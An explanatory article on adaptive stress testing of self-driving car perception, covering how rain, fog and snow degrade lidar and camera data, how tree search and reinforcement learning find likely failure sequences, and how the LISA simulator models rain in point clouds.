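# Adaptive stress testing of lidar and camera perception under simulated weather and sensor disturbances

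## How do lidar and cameras perceive the road, and how does weather disturb them?

Adaptive stress testing (AST) finds failures in software that has to be safe. A search algorithm, using reinforcement learning or tree search, adds disturbances to a simulated system at each time step and looks for the most likely sequence that makes the system fail. Most early work tested decision-making software. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to perception, the part of a self-driving car that turns sensor data into an estimate of the surrounding traffic. In that study, the disturbances are simulated rain, fog, snow or sensor noise, and a failure occurs when the software loses or misjudges a vehicle, which can lead to a collision.

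### What the two sensors measure

A lidar (light detection and ranging) sensor sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the echo from a car 50 metres ahead comes back after a third of a microsecond. The distance is half that time multiplied by the speed of light. *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, in which several laser diodes and a moving mechanism sweep the surroundings. Each sweep yields a set of three-dimensional points called a point cloud, and the sensor can also record how much light came back from each point.

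A lidar's point cloud is accurate but sparse. The nuScenes driving dataset, which Delecki and colleagues used, was recorded with a lidar that has 32 beams and sweeps 20 times a second, and a car far down the road may return only a few points. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that in winter recordings from Michigan, a car's distance and the number of points on it were the best predictors, among the factors they measured, of whether a detector would find it.

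A camera emits no light, so it depends on daylight or lamps, while a lidar uses its own light source. The camera's lens gathers light from the scene, a colour filter and an image sensor turn that light into pixel values, and a processor corrects the result. Pixels record the colour and texture that distinguish a pedestrian from a post, which a lidar point cloud mostly lacks. But an ordinary camera does not measure distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists geometric estimation as the only way for it to obtain depth.

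### One car on its way through the software

An object detector receives the lidar point cloud or the camera image and outputs a box around a car ahead, with a position, a size and (in three dimensions) a heading. A tracker links that box to the boxes from earlier sweeps, which gives the car an identity and a speed. From the track, a prediction module estimates where the car will be over the next few seconds; the one that Delecki and colleagues tested chooses from a fixed set of candidate trajectories. A planner then looks for a path that avoids the predicted positions, and a controller follows it using the steering, throttle and brake (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*).

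Each module works on the output of the one before, so errors pass to later modules. Delecki and colleagues used a search that could delete lidar points from one chosen car in a recorded scene. It deleted none for the first few time steps, then removed 15 points from the front of the car. The detector still found the car but got its heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, so the prediction module predicted that it would drive in the opposite direction to the one it took. The test did not include a planner, but a planner using that prediction could avoid the road the car was leaving and treat the road it was about to enter as free.

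A box rotated by 180 degrees covers the same ground as before, so this detection would have scored as nearly perfect if judged only by its overlap with the true box. That is a good reason to test the steps that follow detection as well as the detector itself, but *ObsDriveBench* (2026) describes most research on bad weather as concerned with low-level tasks such as detection, with the effect on later decisions largely unexplored.

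### Rain, fog and snow in a point cloud

Drops and flakes in the air scatter a laser pulse and absorb some of it. Less light reaches the car and less returns, so the echo weakens, and when it sinks below the sensor's noise level the point disappears. Light that a drop throws straight back arrives early, and the lidar registers a point in empty air, usually close to the sensor. The distances of the remaining points also become noisier. (The equations for the loss of light come later, with the simulation models.)

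The loss of range is clearest in fog. In fog-chamber tests that Zhang and colleagues report, when visibility was 17 metres, a lidar detected a human figure only from 13 metres away, with very few points from which to recognise it. In lighter fog, with 162 metres of visibility, the lidar detected the figure from 47 metres.

Ordinary rain affects lidar mainly when water lands on the sensor's window. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis in which drops in the air caused an almost negligible loss of light, while a drop on the window half as wide as the aperture removed about 25% of the signal and small drops removed up to about 50%. Heavy rain, however, can form patches of dense mist that look like obstacles in the point cloud. Dreissig and colleagues warn that a higher rain rate does not necessarily give a worse point cloud. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent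 Rainfall*, review one experiment with artificial rain in which the echoes weakened as the rain increased while the number of points hardly changed. Weaker echoes and missing points are therefore separate effects, and a simulation that reproduces one correctly may not reproduce the other.

Snowflakes block the line of sight. A car driving on a snowy road also whirls up powder, and Zhang and colleagues show point clouds in which this powder leaves voids in front of and behind the vehicle. They rate the influence of each kind of weather from 0 to 5, and give both snow and dense mist a 5 for lidar.

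Yang and Bos complicate that rating. They ran five lidar detectors on two sets of snowy recordings and found that the detectors got better at finding cars as the snowfall got heavier. Falling snow still acted as noise, and filtering out the flakes in the Michigan data improved average precision, a standard detection score, by 6.72% on average. But even after filtering, detection improved with heavier snowfall, which seems to be because each car returned more points. This probably happened because settled snow makes a car bulkier and covers its mirror-like paint with a matt surface that sends light back even at steep angles. The study covers only cars. Snow may well not make pedestrians easier to detect, and they leave that question to future work.

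### The same weather through a lens

Fog takes away contrast and the edges that an algorithm uses to recognise shapes. It also puts halos around headlamps and street lamps, and at night it scatters light back towards the camera, which spreads glare over the whole image. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) describes these effects for railways, but the optics are the same on a road. Falling raindrops bend and scatter light before it reaches the lens, which smears parts of the image, especially along the edges of objects.

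Water on the camera can be worse than water in the air. Zhang and colleagues note that a single drop on the lens can incapacitate a camera of any resolution. Snowflakes melt on the lens into slush, which may refreeze into an opaque crust. On the same 0-to-5 scale, Zhang and colleagues give heavy rain a 4 for cameras and a 3 for lidar, and fog a 4 for both. Snow gets a 2 or 3 for cameras and a higher grade for lidar. These grades are rough, but they suggest why a vehicle might carry both sensors.

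Downstream software depends on how many objects the detector still finds. In the example images of *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a camera detector found fewer vehicles in rain than in clear weather or fog, and at night it missed pedestrians and buses. A few images are weak evidence, but the drop in rain agrees with the study's measured scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a detector can miss more objects in bad weather while its confidence scores stay the same. This is more troubling because the tracker then receives fewer boxes and no sign that the detector is missing objects.

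### A broken sensor and a sensor out of its depth

These weather conditions disturb the sensors without breaking them. A cracked lens or a failing laser diode is a fault, and the ISO 26262 series of safety standards covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. A lidar that fails to detect a car in heavy rain may be in perfect working order. That case falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now lists for revision. Possenti and colleagues, like much of the perception literature, also call bad weather a "fault", though they treat weather and sensor faults separately in their safety analysis.

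ISO 21448 rests on a pair of terms. A functional insufficiency is a gap in a system's specification or a limit of its technical capability. ISO gives as examples an uncommon road sign that the specification left out and a sensor with limited range. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency and so sets off a reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. (The full definition also covers an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse by people.)

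Xia and colleagues call heavy rain a typical trigger. In the standard's scheme, the lidar's limited range in rain is the functional insufficiency, and a downpour on a fast road with a slow car ahead is the triggering condition. The detector outputs no box for the slow car until it is close, so the vehicle brakes too late, which is the hazardous behaviour. Rain is not a triggering condition in its own right, because a system with a better sensor, or a lower speed limit in the wet, might stay safe in the same downpour. Under the standard, a condition is only a *potential* triggering condition until someone has established that it can start such a chain in a given system. ISO also notes that several conditions can build up gradually before the hazard appears.

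### Why good systems rarely fail in front of their testers

Perception software contains large neural networks, which limits how engineers can test it. White-box methods use a system's internals. The strongest of them prove that a failure cannot happen, but such proofs do not scale to networks with millions of weights. Black-box methods supply inputs and observe outputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so a large network qualifies even when its developers have all its weights. A black-box test that finds no failures does not prove that none exist, but it adds some confidence, and more runs add more.

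A tester also has to decide whether the vehicle can react. In an open-loop test, the software processes recorded data, and its output doesn't change how the car moves. Delecki and colleagues ran this kind of test. They replayed 20-second nuScenes scenes and disturbed the point clouds as they played. The traffic is real, and so is the sensor data before it is disturbed, but the software's errors can't cause a collision.

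In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on what it perceives and a simulated world responds. Zhang and colleagues describe one such test for cameras, in which a classifier processed the images and a decision module acted on its output inside the simulation. The rate of missed objects rose by up to 40% in fog or at night. A closed-loop test can show a crash, but everything in it is artificial.

Testing on real roads avoids artificial conditions, but the weather that matters is rare. As Xia and colleagues point out, nobody can schedule rain, or repeat the same shower with the same traffic. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, precipitation falls about 11% of the time worldwide, and rain above 50 millimetres an hour is rare even in the tropics. A system good enough to be worth testing already copes with ordinary showers, so the remaining failures occur when unusual weather coincides with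 an unlucky arrangement of vehicles. A test fleet could drive for years without meeting that combination.

Simulation lets testers create rain on demand, but it doesn't make failures more likely. If one random run in a million ends in failure, a tester needs a million runs on average to see the first. The number of possible runs is also enormous, because a failure unfolds over time. With only three possible disturbances at each step, 20 steps allow 3²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Corso and colleagues conclude that random search becomes inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare, which is why AST steers the search towards them.

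Whether an error leads to a failure also depends on when it occurs and whether it repeats. One misread image is often harmless, since a tracker can follow a car through a missed detection by extrapolating its earlier motion. The software may lose the car only after several misses in a row, or after a single error at a moment when it corrupts everything that follows, like the 15 missing points. Delecki and colleagues also ran an attack designed for single frames on that same car, removing points at every time step until the detector no longer found it. This failure is much less likely because the disturbance has to occur repeatedly.

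## How does adaptive stress testing search for a failure?

### Origins in aircraft collision avoidance

AST comes from aviation. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) used it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* to test a prototype of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the collision-avoidance system on large aircraft. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, when one comes too close, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The researchers used AST to search for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

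In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) cite 75 million simulated encounters in which the probability of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X was about 0.04%. They had only a compiled version of the software, which they could start and step forward but not look inside. The search controlled how the pilots flew, except that the pilots always obeyed an instruction to climb or descend after a delay of a few seconds. It ran 2,000 simulations for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random simulation found none.

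In one of these failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to react, so one began its climb from below the other. In a test with three aircraft, all three received the same instruction to climb, so obeying it did not separate them vertically. The developers already knew about that weakness, which is decent evidence that the search finds real ones. Other failures needed a pilot to swerve towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered these even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

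Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. AST is a method for the second task. Lee and colleagues explain why finding any failure is not enough on a road. An oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, so a search for any collision would keep finding that one.

### Testing as a decision problem

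AST treats testing as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning for a series of decisions. An MDP has states, actions, a reward for each action, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. A learning algorithm tries many runs to look for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the largest total reward.

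The learner here is the tester's search algorithm, not the car. Its actions are the disturbances, and the car's software is part of the world it acts on. In the perception version by Delecki and colleagues, the search needs only four functions from the simulator:

- *Initialise* returns the sensor data and the system under test to the start of the run.
- *Step* applies one disturbance, updates the system and returns the probability of that disturbance.
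- *Is-terminal* is true when the run has reached its time limit.
- *Is-failure* is true when the system has failed.

None of these functions exposes the inside of the software, so the method works on a black box.

The reward is 0 when a failure occurs and a large penalty, −α, when a run reaches its time limit without one. For each step before the run ends, the reward is log p(a), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance a. Since a probability is never above 1, its logarithm is never above 0, and rarer disturbances receive larger penalties.

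The reward uses logarithms because they turn multiplication into addition. If the disturbances x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ). Its logarithm, log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ), is the log-likelihood of the sequence and the total reward that the search collects on its way to a failure. The logarithm always increases, so the failure sequence with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the logarithm's convexity, which it does not require. They do not discount future rewards, because the sum must count late steps as fully as early ones.

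For continuous disturbances, such as a position error in metres, p is a probability density, which can rank sequences but is not itself a probability. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter in which the aircraft crossed during the pilot's delay, but this is not an estimate of how often that encounter occurs.

The product of the step probabilities is correct only if one disturbance does not change the odds of the next. Lee and colleagues assume this independence over time, but they let the probability depend on the simulator's current state. This helps if the state includes whatever links the steps, such as how hard it is raining. If it doesn't, the score can be badly wrong. Suppose a drop lands on a lidar's window with probability 0.01 and stays for ten sweeps. The event has a probability of about 0.01, but a model that draws a new drop for every sweep gives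 it 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The search will then rank it far below failures that are much rarer in reality.

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) faced a similar problem with traffic in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*. Their search chose discrete manoeuvres, such as a lane change, for the eight cars nearest the vehicle being tested. They argue that writing down the probabilities may be infeasible when such agents depend on one another. They dropped the likelihood term and rewarded the search for reaching states that a classifier, trained on human labels, rated as dangerous. The modified search finds worse behaviour by the vehicle but no longer looks for the most likely failure.

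### How large should the penalty be?

The penalty for a run without a failure must be larger than the penalty for rare disturbances, or the search would score best by disturbing nothing. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, want even a highly unlikely failure to score better than a run without one. Among runs that fail, the more likely ones score better.

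A flat penalty is the same for a near miss and an uneventful run, so many versions add a term for the distance to failure. For ACAS X, this is the distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Lee and colleagues note that a suitable distance measure can greatly speed up the search, because it lets the learner compare two runs that both ended safely.

In practice, a larger penalty α tends to make the search find more failures but less likely ones. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck by adding noise to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. With α at 500, 45% of the search's training runs ended in a collision. With α at 10,000, 96% did, but the average log-likelihood fell from about −2,465 to −5,360. The trend is rough, because results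 did not change smoothly across the settings in between.

### A three-step example

Suppose a tracker estimates the position of a car ahead. At each step the disturbance adds an error of 0, 1 or 2 units, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The errors add up, and the tracker fails if their total reaches 3 within three steps. The run stops as soon as the tracker fails.

| Errors | Outcome | Probability | Log-likelihood |
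|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | no failure | 0.3430 | −1.07 |
| 1, 1, 1 | failure at step 3 | 0.0156 | −4.16 |
| 2, 1 | failure at step 2 | 0.0125 | −4.38 |
| 0, 2, 1 | failure at step 3 | 0.0088 | −4.74 |

Three moderate errors are more likely than a large one plus a moderate one, even though they take a step longer. Two simple strategies would miss them. Choosing the most damaging error at each step gives 2, 2, which has a probability of only 0.0025. Choosing the most likely error at each step gives 0, 0, 0, which does not end in failure. That uneventful run has the highest log-likelihood in the table, so the most likely failure gets a higher reward only if α is above about 3.1.

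The 11 failure sequences in this example have a total probability of 0.085. The most likely one, 1, 1, 1, accounts for 18% of that. Six others combine one large error with one moderate error, with or without a zero, and together account for 71%. The most likely sequence therefore belongs to a much less likely kind of failure than these six. Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure puts an upper bound on the likelihood of every other one. But the bound applies to each sequence separately, so many slightly less likely sequences can still add up to most of the risk.

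### Monte Carlo tree search

Listing every sequence works for three steps and three errors, but not for the 50 steps of continuous pilot commands in the ACAS X tests. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of disturbance sequences from the start of the run and runs most of its simulations on the promising branches. For each disturbance a tried in a state s, the algorithm stores the number of tries, N(s, a), and the average total reward that followed, Q(s, a).

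Each simulation begins at the root. At every state already in the tree, the algorithm selects the disturbance with the largest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where N(s) counts the visits to that state. The first term favours disturbances that have worked well so far. The second is a bonus for those the algorithm has seldom tried: after 100 visits to a state, the square root is 1.07 for a disturbance with 4 tries and 0.28 for one with 60. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus and has to suit the scale of the rewards. In the ACAS X tests it was 100.

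The averages mean little until each disturbance has been tried several times. With continuous disturbances there is always a new one to try, so the algorithm might never return to an old one. Progressive widening prevents this by letting the algorithm add a new disturbance to a state only while the state has fewer than k · N(s)^β disturbances, where N(s) is the number of visits to the state and k and β are constants. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and β to 0.85, which allows about 25 disturbances after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

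When the simulation reaches a state that isn't in the tree, the algorithm adds it and finishes the run with random disturbances, a stage called the rollout. It then goes back along the path and updates N(s, a) and Q(s, a) at each step. It raises N(s, a) by one, then moves Q(s, a) towards the total reward the run earned from that step on, by 1/N(s, a) of the difference, which keeps Q equal to the average. The tree does not record rollouts, and the best sequence may occur during one, so Lee and colleagues also store the best complete run.

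In the tracker example, a random rollout ends in failure 51% of the time if the first error is 2, but only 16% of the time if it is 1. With a heavy penalty for not failing, the early averages therefore favour 2, although the most likely failure starts with 1. The bonus makes the algorithm go back to 1 and look further. In a problem this small, random runs would also find that failure, since one in 64 produces 1, 1, 1.

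This form of MCTS converges to the best sequence if it can run unlimited simulations. A real search stops early, so it returns the most likely failure it found, which may not be the most likely one overall. The search found no collision in 82 of the ACAS X encounters, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a collision was impossible in those encounters or the search had missed one.

### Random seeds as disturbances

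The search has to return to earlier states, which is a problem when it cannot read the simulator's state. Lee and colleagues solved this by using seeds for the simulator's random number generator as the actions in their version of MCTS. A seed is the generator's starting value, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. At each step the search picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. Replaying the seeds so far from the beginning brings the simulator back to the same point, so the list of seeds takes the place of the state.

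This approach only requires that a tester can set the simulator's seed, which is easy even in a large program with many parts that each keep their own memory. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied it to software from a commercial flight management system under development in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*.

Seeds also make it easy to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators with the same seeds and looked for encounters in which only one failed. They searched 27,000 sequences for each kind of failure and found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. A developer could compare two versions of a perception system in the same way.

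The drawback of searching over seeds is that they have no meaningful order. Seed 4,001 might shift a car's perceived position by 10 centimetres and seed 4,002 by two metres in the other direction. If the search finds that an error of 50 centimetres causes a failure, it can't try 40 centimetres next, although a smaller error would probably be more likely. It can only draw more seeds until one produces a more likely failure. Each seed also fixes all the random quantities in a time step, so a useful error in one quantity comes with unwanted noise in the others.

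Some simulators let the search set the random quantities directly. The JuliaHub documentation for AdaStress, an open-source AST package, calls this a grey-box simulation.

### A neural network in place of the tree

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) uses a neural network to choose the disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a version in which the network takes the state of the simulation as input and outputs the centre of a normal distribution. The search draws the next disturbance from that distribution. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network so that disturbances with high rewards become more likely. The disturbances are continuous, so the network can reduce an error of 50 centimetres to 40. It also applies what it learns in one state to similar states.

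In work first presented in 2018, Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles an hour. At each step, the search set six numbers for every pedestrian: the acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity, each in two directions. A tracker smoothed the measurements before they reached the driving model, a simple formula for following traffic. The formula treated the nearest pedestrian on the road as a car to stop behind and ignored anyone still on the kerb.

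| Scenario | MCTS simulator calls | MCTS reward | MCTS reward, noise set to zero | DRL simulator calls | DRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m back | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m back | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that DRL needs less than 1% of the simulator calls that MCTS does. That is true in the first and third scenarios, but in the second DRL needed 43% as many. The counts also measure different things. The MCTS count is the average number of calls before a collision first appeared, multiplied by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence. The DRL count seems to cover the whole of training. Without the factor of 100, MCTS found its first collision in the second scenario after about 18,500 calls,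 far fewer than the DRL total.

The rewards are better evidence for DRL, which found the higher-scoring collision in all three scenarios. Part of its lead comes from the limits of the seeds MCTS used. Every seed produces some sensor noise, so MCTS could not reduce the noise to zero, and small penalties added up over the run. With two pedestrians, the same seed controlled both, so MCTS could not make one move less erratically without changing how the other moved. But DRL still scored higher when Koren and colleagues recalculated the MCTS rewards without noise.

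Those rewards are not true log-likelihoods, though, because the penalty at each step was log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a disturbance lies from the average in units of its normal spread. This substitute can change how sequences of disturbances rank. Under a normal distribution, two disturbances with M = 1 are more likely than one with M = 2 and one with M = 0, but the substitute gives them a larger total penalty (1.39 against 1.10). It therefore favours a few large disturbances over many small ones and exaggerates the harm done by the noise in the MCTS results.

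The study's disturbances included sensor errors, but the best solutions used very few of them. DRL left the measurements almost unchanged and caused collisions through the pedestrians' movements. Koren and colleagues blame the car in the second scenario because it ignored a person walking towards the crossing until that person stepped onto the road. This flaw in the driving rule would remain even with perfect sensors. They blame the pedestrian in the other two scenarios and suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible.

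DRL also has drawbacks. According to *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), the early DRL solver needed the simulator's state at every step and a separate training run for every starting condition. A recurrent network, which carries memory between steps, removes the first requirement. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) name recurrent networks and tree search over past actions as the two main approaches when the simulator's state is hidden. They chose a recurrent network to test collision avoidance on ships.

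In Warner and colleagues' tests of a simulated truck, AST with a trained deep solver caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, while 2,000 random simulations produced none. The 94.6% is not an estimate of how often the truck would crash, because the search was choosing the noise. The failures it found all followed much the same pattern, a problem called mode collapse. Another method, which trained a diffusion model to generate dangerous noise, caused collisions in only 3.1% of its runs, but these were more likely, with an average log-likelihood of −1,491 against −2,870 for AST. So AST can settle on failures that are far from the most likely, even though it explicitly rewards likelihood.

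The result also depends on tuning. When Warner and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, to about three times its default, the share of training runs with a collision fell from 96% to 3%. Cutting it to a sixth of the default had the same effect. A tester who tried only one of these two settings might have concluded that the truck was nearly impossible to crash.

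### Making the estimate fail

In the aircraft and crossing tests, a failure was an event in the simulated world, either two aircraft coming too close or a car hitting a person. Sensor errors mattered only if they led to such an event. Delecki and colleagues instead search for disturbances that make the system's estimate of the world wrong, while the true traffic moves as recorded. A failure occurs when, for example, the tracker places a car more than 2 metres from its true position or loses it.

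The tester therefore needs to know the actual position of every vehicle, which the recorded scenes provide as labelled boxes. *is-failure* compares the estimate with these labels. Delecki and colleagues count only errors that the disturbances cause, since the software also makes mistakes on clean data. They would let manufacturers and policymakers decide how large an error counts as a failure.

The hidden state is now the perception system's estimate of the surrounding traffic, which depends on every sweep the system has processed. This suits a search over sequences, and Delecki and colleagues kept Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with random seeds as actions.

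The reward used by Delecki and colleagues has no distance-to-failure term, although position error seems an obvious candidate. Every run without a failure receives the same penalty, so until the search finds its first failure, the rewards differ only by how likely the disturbances are. This favours mild disturbances, which are presumably the least likely to make the tracker fail. Adding a term for the largest tracking error so far might help the search find failures sooner, but they did not test one.

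The search also needs a weather model that fits the *step* function, which must turn a seed into a disturbed point cloud and return the probability of that disturbance. Delecki and colleagues chose a weather simulator that could generate rain but did neither, so they modified it to accept a seed and compute the log-likelihood of the rain effects it sampled.

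## How are rain, fog and snow simulated in lidar data?

Delecki and colleagues modified a weather simulator called LISA. It changes a point cloud recorded in clear weather, point by point, into one that a lidar might have recorded in rain, snow or fog. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. They developed it to produce training data, because nobody can record an identical street scene in both dry weather and heavy rain. Starting from a real recording also suits AST, because the labelled boxes remain valid.

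### How much light comes back

The extinction coefficient, α, is the rate at which a beam loses light per metre of air through scattering and absorption. According to the Beer–Lambert law, a beam that starts with intensity I₀ has the intensity

I = I₀ · e^(−αR)

after R metres. The echo has to return through the same air, so the loss applies twice and the factor becomes e^(−2αR). If α is 0.01 per metre, 61% of the light reaches a car 50 metres away, but only 37% survives the trip there and back.

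An echo also weakens with distance in clear air. The beam is narrow enough to land entirely on the car, but the car's surface scatters the light in all directions, and the share that enters the receiver falls with the square of the distance. LISA therefore calculates the power of an echo as

P = ρ · e^(−2αR) / R²

where ρ is the reflectivity of the surface, which is high for white paint and low for a tyre. The units are arbitrary, because the algorithm only compares echoes with each other and with a detection threshold.

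Kilic and colleagues derive the threshold from the sensor's maximum range, R_max, which manufacturers print in their data sheets:

P_min = 0.9 / R_max²

The weakest echo that the lidar can measure is the one from a surface with a reflectivity of 0.9 at the maximum range in clear air.

### Extinction in rain and fog

The extinction coefficient α depends on the number and size of the drops in the air. Kilic and colleagues take the number of drops of each size from the Marshall–Palmer distribution, in which the number falls exponentially with size and heavier rain has a larger share of big drops. For each size, they multiply the number of drops by the area over which one drop removes light from the beam, then add the results to get α. They calculate that area with Mie theory, the exact solution for light scattered by a sphere.

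They check the result against a simpler formula, which predicts measured extinction in rain to within 25%:

α = 1.45 × (rain rate)^0.64

The rain rate is in millimetres per hour and α is in decibels per kilometre. For 30 mm/h, α is 12.8 dB/km. Ten decibels correspond to a factor of ten, so multiplying by ln(10)/10 (0.23) converts this to 2.9 per kilometre, or 0.0029 per metre. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the rain rate raises α by only 56%.

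For fog, α is calculated from the visibility V, which meteorologists define as the distance over which a beam loses 95% of its light. This gives e^(−αV) = 0.05, so α = ln(20)/V, or roughly 3 divided by the visibility in metres. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same conversion, with α ranging from 0.005 per metre (a visibility of 600 metres) to 0.06 per metre (50 metres). Rain of 30 mm/h weakens the beam as much as a thin mist with a visibility of about a kilometre.

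### How far the lidar sees

Setting an echo equal to the threshold gives the greatest distance at which the lidar can measure a surface. With LISA's formulas, that distance is the R that solves

R · e^(αR) = R_max · √(ρ / 0.9)

Kilic and colleagues set R_max to 120 metres for the Velodyne lidar behind the KITTI driving dataset. For a dark surface with a reflectivity of 0.1, the right-hand side is then 40 metres.

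| Weather | α per metre | Range, reflectivity 0.1 | Range, reflectivity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0 | 40 m | 120 m |
| Rain, 30 mm/h | 0.0029 | 36 m | 92 m |
| Fog, 50 m visibility | 0.060 | 16 m | 26 m |

Heavy rain shortens the range by only 4 metres for the dark surface but by 28 metres for the bright one, because the loss grows with path length. Fog brings their ranges much closer together. A surface that reflects nine times as much light is visible from three times as far in clear air, but from only 1.6 times as far in the fog.

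The result is sensitive to R_max. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) reports that recordings from a 64-beam Velodyne lidar suggest an effective range of 80 metres, although the manual gives 120. With 80 metres in the formula, the dark surface disappears beyond 27 metres in clear air, so this correction reduces the range more than the heavy rain does.

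### The LISA algorithm, point by point

An average loss of light describes the effect of small drops well, but a large drop close to the sensor can send back a stronger echo than the car behind it. LISA therefore includes all drops in the average loss and also places the larger ones (above 0.05 millimetres) individually, at random.

For each recorded point, the algorithm first estimates how many of these drops the beam meets on its way. The beam spreads by 3 milliradians, so it is 9 centimetres wide at 30 metres and forms a thin cone of about 64 litres. With the usual constants for the Marshall–Palmer distribution, rain of 30 mm/h puts about 230 drops in that cone.

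Each drop then receives a random diameter and a random distance. The cone widens, so most drops lie far from the sensor: the share within a distance r is (r/R)³. Of the 230 drops, on average only 0.23 are within the first 3 metres. A water drop reflects about 2% of the light that hits it head-on, and it catches only part of the beam. Its echo is

P_drop = ρ_drop · e^(−2αr) / r² · (D / b)²

where D is the diameter of the drop and b is the width of the beam at that distance. (The last factor cannot exceed 1.) Since b grows in proportion to r, the echo of a drop falls with the fourth power of distance, while the echo of a car falls with the square. This is why false points in rain cluster around the sensor.

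The algorithm keeps only the strongest of the drop echoes and compares it with the echo of the target. There are three outcomes:

- The point disappears if both echoes are below the threshold.
- A false point takes its place if the drop's echo is stronger than the target's. The new point lies in the same direction but at the distance of the drop.
- Otherwise the point stays, with a lower intensity and a random error in its distance.

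In rain of 30 mm/h, a dark car (ρ = 0.1) at 30 metres produces an echo of 9.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the threshold of 6.25 × 10⁻⁵. A drop 2 millimetres wide at 3 metres produces a stronger echo, 10.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the lidar registers a point at 3 metres and none on the car. If the same drop is 4 metres away, its echo falls to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ and the lidar registers the car. Only about one beam in 200 meets a drop that large within 3 metres, but a sweep has tens of thousands of points, so false points are routine.

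The error in the surviving points grows as the echo weakens. Its standard deviation is ΔR / √(2 · SNR), where ΔR is 9 centimetres and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the threshold is taken as the noise level, the error is about 6 centimetres for a barely detectable echo and 2 centimetres for one ten times stronger. Both are far below the 2-metre error that counts as a tracking failure, so missing and false points are more likely to cause failures. Kilic and colleagues likewise conclude that missing points contribute most to missed detections.

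LISA simulates snow the same way as rain, but with a particle size distribution and precipitation rate for snow. Snow scatters more light back than rain, so the simulated scans contain more false points near the sensor.

### Weak spots in the rain model

The threshold can delete points even without rain. A recorded point at 50 metres with a reflectivity of 0.1 has a clear-air echo of 4 × 10⁻⁵, so LISA removes it even at a rain rate close to zero, although the real lidar did measure it. How often this happens depends on how the recorded intensities are scaled. A stress test would then attribute losses to rain that come from the sensor settings. A simple check is to run the simulator with the rain rate at zero and count the missing points.

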